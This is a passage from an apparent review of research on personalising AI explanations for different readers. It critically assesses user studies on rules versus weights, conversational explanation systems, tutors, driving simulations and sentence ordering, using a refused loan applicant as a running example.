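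The study reports 27,600 trials with 340 people. Participants predicted an AI's classification of wines or mushrooms in 40 trials (forward simulation), then tried to reverse its decision in another 40 by changing one attribute (counterfactual simulation). Each person was given explanations as weights, rules or a hybrid that showed one or the other at random. In some trials the explanation was visible, and in others people had to remember it.

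Rules helped most while people could see them. With the rules on screen, accuracy in forward simulation was 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine, and without them it was 63.9% for both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, so people seem to have absorbed them more easily. For wine, people working from memory did better if they had learned weights (72.3%) than if they had learned rules (63.9%). For mushrooms, where the attributes affected the outcome in less regular ways, people did worse with visible weights (65.6%) than with visible rules (78.7%). Which kind of explanation worked better depended on the data and on whether people had to remember it.

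Counterfactual simulation was harder. For wine, people reversed the AI's decision in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, while for mushrooms the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Some attempts failed because the explanations only approximated the AI. A change that just crossed the threshold in the tree did not always cross the AI's threshold. In the simulations, readers who moved further past the threshold succeeded more often.

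With the hybrid, hiding the explanation again made no significant difference to predictions. CoXAM suggests that these people mostly used rules, because following a tree was faster. But the hybrid never showed weights and rules together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lender should print both on one page.

CoXAM reproduced the group results well. Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility, its average accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for forward simulation and 0.72 for counterfactual simulation. But personalisation requires predicting what one person will do. The reported fit for forward simulation implies that CoXAM gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 58% to 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers had fitted CoXAM to these same answers, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

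*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes a second program, which covers local feature-based explanations. Some readers saw only how important each feature was, and others also saw which way it pushed the prediction. CoAX represents readers mainly as comparing a new case with similar ones they remember. They may compare all cases on the same few features or each case on the features its explanation marks as important, or they may look for patterns in the importance scores alone. Readers may also add up the pushes in each direction. The researchers fitted each strategy to 18 answers at a time from 335 people and kept the one that fitted best.

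When people could see the direction of each feature's effect, the best-fitting strategy was always to add the effects up. When they saw only importance, they used different strategies, and 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, fitted a strategy that ignores the explanation. This suggests that designers could help many readers at once by showing directions. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants.

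CoAX matched group averages more closely than CoXAM did (a correlation of 0.988), and it gave people's answers a typical probability of 63% to 73%. But it has more settings to adjust, and each person gave only 18 answers. On a standard measure that penalises each setting, where lower is better, CoAX scored between 25.7 and 26.0 on average, while guessing by coin flip would score 25.0. A single session therefore reveals little about how one person reasons.

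Neither study tested whether a program fitted to a person's answers with rules can predict how she would do with weights, which is what a lender would most need to know about an applicant. The researchers recommend using the programs to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in studies with real people. Designers could already use the programs this way to discard explanations that nearly every simulated reader gets wrong.

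### Letting the reader ask

A system that can hold a conversation doesn't have to predict what a person will understand, because she can tell it what she doesn't. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early system of this kind, built for models that work on tables of data. Suppose the refused applicant types "What if I earned 55,000?" A language model translates her question into a short command to set income to 55,000 and predict again. A separate program runs the command on the lender's model, and the system puts the result into a prewritten sentence. If she asks which features mattered, the system computes several feature-based explanations and picks the one that best matches how the lender's model behaves when those features change.

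The language model never writes the answer, so it cannot introduce a made-up number, but it can turn a question into the wrong command. On three test sets, the best version produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of questions. The system forces every command to be valid, so a wrong command can return a correct answer to a different question, and the applicant may not notice.

Forty-five health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard of charts. If "could not determine" counts as wrong, the health workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Both groups were also much faster with TalkToModel. But people could answer most of the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient, by typing them into TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues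 showed that conversation helps people find facts about a model, but they did not test whether people could then predict what the model would do.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chat with fixed options, the same chat with added comments on the features they had relied on, or a free conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

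The paper's abstract reports better understanding with the chat than with the dashboard, but the planned test found no significant difference. The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse on "objective feature understanding" than every other group that received explanations. This measure compares the three features that people said had influenced their own decision with the features that mattered most to the AI. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly, so the result is hard to interpret.

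The results on reliance are clearer. When people's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 57% of the time with advice alone, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with GPT-4. Final accuracy hardly differed between groups. The comparison with GPT-4 was exploratory because He and colleagues added that group after registering their plan. They suspect that fluent answers gave people an illusion of understanding. Newer models write better than GPT-4, which could make the illusion stronger.

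A language model can also tailor an explanation without a conversation. *ProfileXAI* (2025), for example, describes a system that writes different versions for machine-learning experts, experts in the subject and non-technical users. These versions do not always suit their intended readers. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for three levels of education, and people acting as teachers recognised the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third by chance. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), five computer scientists matched explanations of task plans to the intended kind of reader 49.8% of the time in one case study and 62.4% in another.

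In Munduku's experiment, readers answered 86.5% of questions correctly when the order of an explanation followed their own earlier writing, but only 73.0% with a version that relied on a language model and a profile. Explanations that look good also may not help people learn. In exploratory results from *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), learners given highly rated explanations from a language model did no better than those working alone, while short explanations by experts helped learners who had started out stronger.

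The main risk is that a fluent, tailored explanation misstates what the model computed. Truss and colleagues had a language model describe charts from images, so if it misread a bar, it would pass the error on to the reader in confident prose. Tailoring can also cause errors. If the applicant writes that she has worked hard to build up savings, a language model may reassure her that they count in her favour, although the lender's score ignores them. The lender can catch some of these errors automatically by running the score, which can check "With an income of 55,000 you would have been approved" but not "Your finances looked unstable". Explanations limited to checkable sentences would be safer, though duller to read.

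### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Data needed | Privacy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring traits | A questionnaire or minutes of recorded behaviour, plus experiments that link traits to explanations | Reveals personality, which a lender could misuse | Puts people in the wrong group |
| Learning a personal measure | About ten minutes of choices, or some 80 timed answers | Reveals taste in models, or speed of reasoning | Learns what she likes, or mistakes noise for a difference |
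| Simulating the reader | Dozens of answers to test questions | Reveals how well she remembers and reasons | Fits the group but not her |
| Conversation | Only her questions | Stores whatever she chooses to type | Answers the wrong question, or answers fluently but falsely |

For a lender whose applicants visit once, conversation is the only practical choice of the four. The others need more time than most applicants would give, although they might suit loan officers who use the same score every day. But a conversation helps only people who know what to ask. The applicant who wrongly expected her brother to get a loan thought she understood the decision, so she would have had no reason to ask more.

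The lender could ask her a question instead. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) tests participants at the end with 16 single-choice questions on how the model works and where it goes wrong. The lender could ask one such question during the conversation, such as whether someone who earns 30,000 and has missed one payment would get the loan. If the applicant wrongly says yes, the lender can show her how income and missed payments combine, without knowing anything about her personality. If she correctly says no, she may have guessed, so a second question would be worth the few seconds it takes.

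## Do explanations fitted to the person work better?

If a lender tailors an explanation to the kind of reader an applicant is, the effort is worthwhile only if that explanation works better than the best single explanation the lender could give everyone. Few experiments have included that comparison. Working better than no explanation, or than one picked at random, is easier and doesn't justify personalising.

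### Music explanations for three traits

*Knowing me, knowing you* (Millecamp, Conati and Verbert, 2022) followed up the 2019 playlist experiment with explanations tailored to three traits: need for cognition, musical sophistication and openness. For each trait, the researchers designed one explanation of song recommendations for people low in it and another for people high in it. The designs differed in how much detail they gave and whether they appeared with the songs or only on request. Participants used both versions for a trait while making playlists, such as eight songs for a relaxing activity, so the researchers could see which version each person preferred.

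People low in musical sophistication preferred the version made for them, which was brief and required no musical knowledge. People low in openness also preferred their own version. People high in either trait had no significant preference. Taken at face value, this is a reason to give everyone the version made for the low group. For need for cognition, everyone preferred the version made for people high in the trait, so matching explanations to it would only have given some people a version they liked less.

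A difference that is not significant can still be real. Suppose 80% of people low in musical sophistication prefer the brief version and 60% of people high in it prefer the detailed one. If the two groups are the same size, giving everyone the brief version would suit 60% of people, while giving each group the version most of its members prefer would suit 70%. But a study with 30 people in the second group would probably miss that group's preference, because a split of 18 to 12 or wider would occur about one time in three even if nobody had a real preference. A crossover at the high end could therefore exist without having been detected.

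Millecamp and colleagues advise showing explanations for all the songs at once by default, and making them optional for people low in need for cognition. A button that hides the explanations would make them optional for everyone, without a questionnaire to identify those people.

### A tutor that opens its own explanations

The tutoring experiment in which conscientiousness seemed to reverse the effect of explanations did not personalise them, but it gave later researchers a reason to try. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, recruited 72 students. The program gave 25 of them no hints because they were doing well without them. Of the other 47, 30 could open explanations of their hints, and 24 did. The researchers compared these 24 with the 17 who had no explanations. The students who opened explanations closed 49% of the gap between their first test score and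 full marks, compared with 45% for those without. The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.12) and could easily be chance. However, the students who opened explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful.

Conscientiousness was the only one of 11 characteristics that significantly changed the effect on learning (p = 0.035). With 11 tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low about one time in three. Leaving out the six students who never opened an explanation also weakens the comparison, because everyone remaining in that group had chosen to open one.

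Conati and colleagues suggest that the tutor encourage students who are low in conscientiousness or read well to open explanations, and perhaps discourage the others. This advice contradicts itself for a student who is low in conscientiousness and reads poorly. The explanations might help her learn more but also make the hints more confusing.

The study also found that students low in need for cognition spent less time looking at the explanations. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, therefore redesigned the explanations, without changing their content, for students low in both traits, who seemed likely to benefit but unlikely to read them. The first page now opened automatically next to the hint, and students who tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds saw a message with a reason to read it and a prompt to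 confirm that they wanted to close it.

Of 36 students low in both traits, 20 used the new version and 16 used the original. Those using the new version looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for those using the original. They also closed about 70% of the gap to full marks, compared with 20% for the original group (d = 2.88, p < 0.001).

An effect this large is hard to believe, because it would mean that the average student with the new version learned more than 99% of the students with the original. In the 2021 study, students with no explanations had closed 45% of the gap, so part of what needs explaining is why those with the original version did so badly. Reading time doesn't obviously account for it. Two students with the original version spent unusually long on the later pages, at 171 and 227 seconds per hint, and both learned very little.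 Attention and learning correlated at 0.5 across all students, but two groups that differ in both will produce such a correlation even if reading more doesn't help anyone within either group.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that a tutor should treat students differently, because everyone in the experiment was low in both traits. If other students also learned more when the explanation opened by itself, it should open for everyone. The earlier result gives some reason to expect the opposite for highly conscientious students, so an experiment to test this would have to include them.

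The students' reasons for ignoring the original explanations suggest that some of the problem was ordinary interface design. Of the nine who never opened them, three had not noticed the button, four saw no need and two wanted to concentrate on the task. The warning message had little effect, since seven of the ten students who saw it closed the explanation anyway. Students learned more from the new version but tended to rate it as more confusing and distracting, although the differences in ratings were not significant. A system that adapted to ratings might therefore have gone back to the original version.

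In *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent*, Hostetter, Conati and colleagues (2023) tested a tutor for probability problems. It suggested whether a student should solve the next problem alone, work on it with the tutor or let the tutor solve it. Some students also got a one-sentence explanation fitted to whether they cared more about learning or about finishing efficiently. They learned more than students who got suggestions alone or no suggestions. The study had no group in which every student got the same explanation, so any sensible explanation might have produced the gain, even one not fitted to the student.

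### Directions in a simulated city

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports driving experiments that compared personalized explanations with alternatives, including a good single type of explanation for everyone. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an AI suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a picture with highlighted regions or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a clue, such as a mention of the weather, that participants had learned to look for.

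In the first experiment, 30 people made nine drives, with one kind of explanation per drive. They liked the sentences best (p < 0.001) and followed fewer wrong suggestions with them than with the pictures (p = 0.002). Decision trees took longer to read, but people using them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. People did not perform best with the kind they preferred, so asking for their preference would not have shown which kind to give them.

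In the second experiment, with 60 people, the AI adapted to each driver. It counted her mistakes with each kind of explanation and the times she said she would not want that kind again. It also predicted whether she was about to take a wrong turn. The chance of showing her a given kind was

λ × (its share by preference) + (1 − λ) × (its share by performance),

where λ is high when the AI expects her to go the right way. Suppose a driver likes pictures but makes mistakes with them, so that pictures get a share of 60% by preference and 10% by performance. With λ at 0.9, she sees a picture 55% of the time. With λ at 0.1, when a mistake looks likely, she sees one only 15% of the time.

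Each participant tried this balanced method and one alternative:

| Alternative | Wrong suggestions followed | What people liked |
|---|---|---|
| A random kind each time | Fewer with the balanced method (p = 0.03) | The balanced method (p = 0.04) |
| Chosen by preference only | Fewer with the balanced method (p = 0.02) | Preference only, when asked at each junction (p = 0.02) |
| Chosen by performance only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
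| Sentences for everyone | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When the AI chose explanations by preference alone, people were happier with each explanation, but they followed more bad advice and took longer routes (p = 0.04). This is direct evidence against personalising by preference, at least where mistakes matter. Choosing explanations at random is a weak alternative, though, because people often get a kind that works badly for nearly everyone. The balanced method showed no advantage over giving everyone explanations in sentences.

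Silva and colleagues see this as a success because the balanced method did about as well as the best kind of explanation, which designers in a new field wouldn't know in advance. They conclude that the method would save designers a preliminary study, but its predictions came from a neural network they had trained partly on their own first experiment. The method also relies on counting mistakes, which requires knowing the right turn at every junction, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan officer's decision was a mistake. And if the 60 people were divided evenly, only about 15 tried each alternative. With groups that small, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so the balanced method could be moderately better or worse than giving everyone sentences.

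### The same sentences in a different order

The clearest gain so far comes from Munduku's 2026 experiment, which changed only the order of the sentences in an explanation. First, 122 people read six facts about each of four everyday offers, such as a mobile-phone plan, and wrote freely about them. A program used their writing to estimate which kinds of fact each person emphasized most, such as the price or how to get there. Later, the same people read four recommendations, such as one for a concert, each with a six-sentence explanation. Each of the four explanations had its sentences in a different order. The text then disappeared, and they answered two questions about it.

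| Source of the order | Correct answers | Fully agreed that they understood |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own earlier writing | 86.5% | 63.1% |
| Another participant's writing | 66.0% | 32.8% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% | 34.4% |
| A language model given the reader's profile | 73.0% | 44.3% |

There is strong evidence (p < 0.001) that readers understood more with their own order than with a stranger's, as personalisation requires. Every participant's order was also shown to someone else, so the first two rows draw on the same 122 orders, and the gap of about 20 points is unlikely to come from some orders being better for everyone. Readers given their own order didn't spend longer reading and were no more willing to accept the recommendation.

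Other researchers need to repeat the experiment, partly because the effect is so large. Rearranging a text of about 70 words cut wrong answers from 34% to 13.5%. The language model's order also did better than the reader's own for one of the four recommendations (78.3% against 73.4%), although Munduku did not design the study to examine single recommendations. No group saw an order that a skilled writer had chosen to suit everyone. The closest to that was the average order, which did no better than a stranger's.

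The questions tested what people remembered about the event and whether they could combine two facts about it, but not whether they could predict what the system would recommend next. For the lender, the result suggests that an applicant might take in a refusal letter better if it began with the facts she usually thinks about first. It does not show whether she would then correctly predict her brother's result.

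### One good explanation, or a choice

Improving an explanation for everyone doesn't require knowing anything about the individual reader. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people given explanations they could act on had an average error of 2.52, about 17% lower than the 3.05 for people given empty explanations and 12% lower than the 2.87 for people given none. When Truss and colleagues added the same kind of text to everyone's charts, people who had seen fewer such charts before had a larger increase in how well they felt they understood, but this doesn't justify writing a separate version for them. When Palod and colleagues divided people by how well they knew each question, arguments for and against the AI's answer again led to the best accuracy and the fewest accepted mistakes.

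A default explanation can also fail to help. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared explanations of how a system picks something for a group. Neither a text nor a version with a graph produced significantly better understanding than no explanation, either on a test (p = 0.23) or in people's own ratings of how well they understood (p = 0.10). A lender should test its standard letter before it spends anything on variants.

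Some useful divisions between readers take almost no effort to make. Hospital staff, for example, already know who is a patient and who is a clinician. Bahel and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Kim and colleagues showed both groups two levels of detail. The patients, who had a speech impairment, preferred less detail, while the clinicians preferred more.

Users can also choose how much explanation they see. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) built a system that recommended tweets to researchers and students based on their publications. The basic explanation used colours to link each tweet to the person's interests and gave a similarity score. One click opened a chart comparing each interest with each keyword in the tweet, and another opened a diagram of how the algorithm worked. Thirty-one people rated all three levels of explanation for qualities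 such as trust and satisfaction.

Of the 26 people who commented on having several levels, 23 found the choice helpful. Some said that the right amount of detail depended on the situation, which a personality test could not measure. One wrote that "when something goes wrong, I might be interested in more detailed explanations". Five people would have preferred that the system choose one explanation to suit them.

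Chatti and colleagues also looked for links between six personal characteristics and seven ratings, and found six significant interactions, with p-values between 0.030 and 0.048. With 42 tests, about two would be significant by chance, and real effects would usually produce some much lower p-values. The oddest result was that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, were the least satisfied with the most detailed explanation. Their comments suggest this was because the diagram used made-up values in small print, and they had wanted to see their own data. The lender would do better to fix such a diagram than to hide it from these people.

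This study shows that people like having a choice of explanations, but it doesn't show that they choose well, because nobody took a test of understanding and no group had to use a single fixed explanation. The drivers who got the explanations they liked followed more bad advice, and most of the students with the original tutor never opened its explanations. A reasonable compromise is to show everyone the essential part of the explanation and put the rest behind a button.

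For example, suppose 30% of applicants need the full calculation to understand their refusal. If they have to press a button to see it and only two thirds of those who need it do, 10% of all applicants miss it. If a system instead guesses who needs it, and is right about 70% of those who do and 70% of those who don't, 9% of all applicants miss it, which is hardly better, and another 21% get a calculation they don't need.

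### The costs of personalising

Students in the 2021 tutoring study took tests of 11 characteristics, in a session that lasted up to three hours. Few loan applicants would do anything similar to get a clearer letter. Those who did would reveal how conscientious they are, and the lender might use that to set their interest rate. Inferring traits from behaviour, which is often suggested instead, would save applicants the effort but wouldn't protect their privacy. It would be safer for the lender to record only settings the applicant chose, such as "short" or "with figures", and to keep these from the staff and software that decide on loans.

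Any system that sorts people into groups will misclassify some of them. Bahel and colleagues counted students as low in conscientiousness if they scored below 5.5 out of 7 on a two-question scale. A student who answered one question one point lower could drop from 5.5 to 5 and join the group that supposedly needs prompting. Explanations written by language models also reflect the models' assumptions about what each group is like. In one case study in *Mind the Prompt*, the computer scientists who judged the explanations recognised 90% of those written for AI experts but only 23% of those written for non-experts. Defenders of personalisation can answer that a label only sets the starting point and that readers can switch to another version. This works if the system shows readers that other versions exist.

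Different explanations can also make consistent decisions look inconsistent. Suppose two applicants with the same record compare their letters. The lender told one that an income of 55,000 would have been enough, and the other that one fewer missed payment would have been. Both statements are true, but the applicants may suspect that the lender judged them by different rules. An officer handling their complaints would also need to know which letter each had received. The lender can avoid most of these problems by keeping the facts the same and varying only their order, as Munduku did, or by attaching the same full calculation to every letter.

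The most serious risk is that a personalised explanation may tell people what they already believe. Tintarev and Masthoff tested explanations that mentioned only the attributes each user cared about most. Conati and colleagues report that people were more satisfied with these explanations but not with the recommended items. Munduku adds that people made less effective decisions. An explanation can also persuade without informing. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026), interviews suggested that mentioning films a person had already seen could make them keener to watch a new one. This is useful for a film service, but it doesn't show that the person understood why the system picked the film. Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026) warn that fluent text from a language model can make a recommendation seem more personal than the model behind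 it is.

The lender can adapt an explanation to an applicant's beliefs without agreeing with them. If it knows that she thinks income decides everything, it can begin with her income and then point out that her missed payments lowered her score more. Requiring every letter to name the input that counted most against the applicant would protect readers whose beliefs the lender has guessed wrongly or doesn't know.
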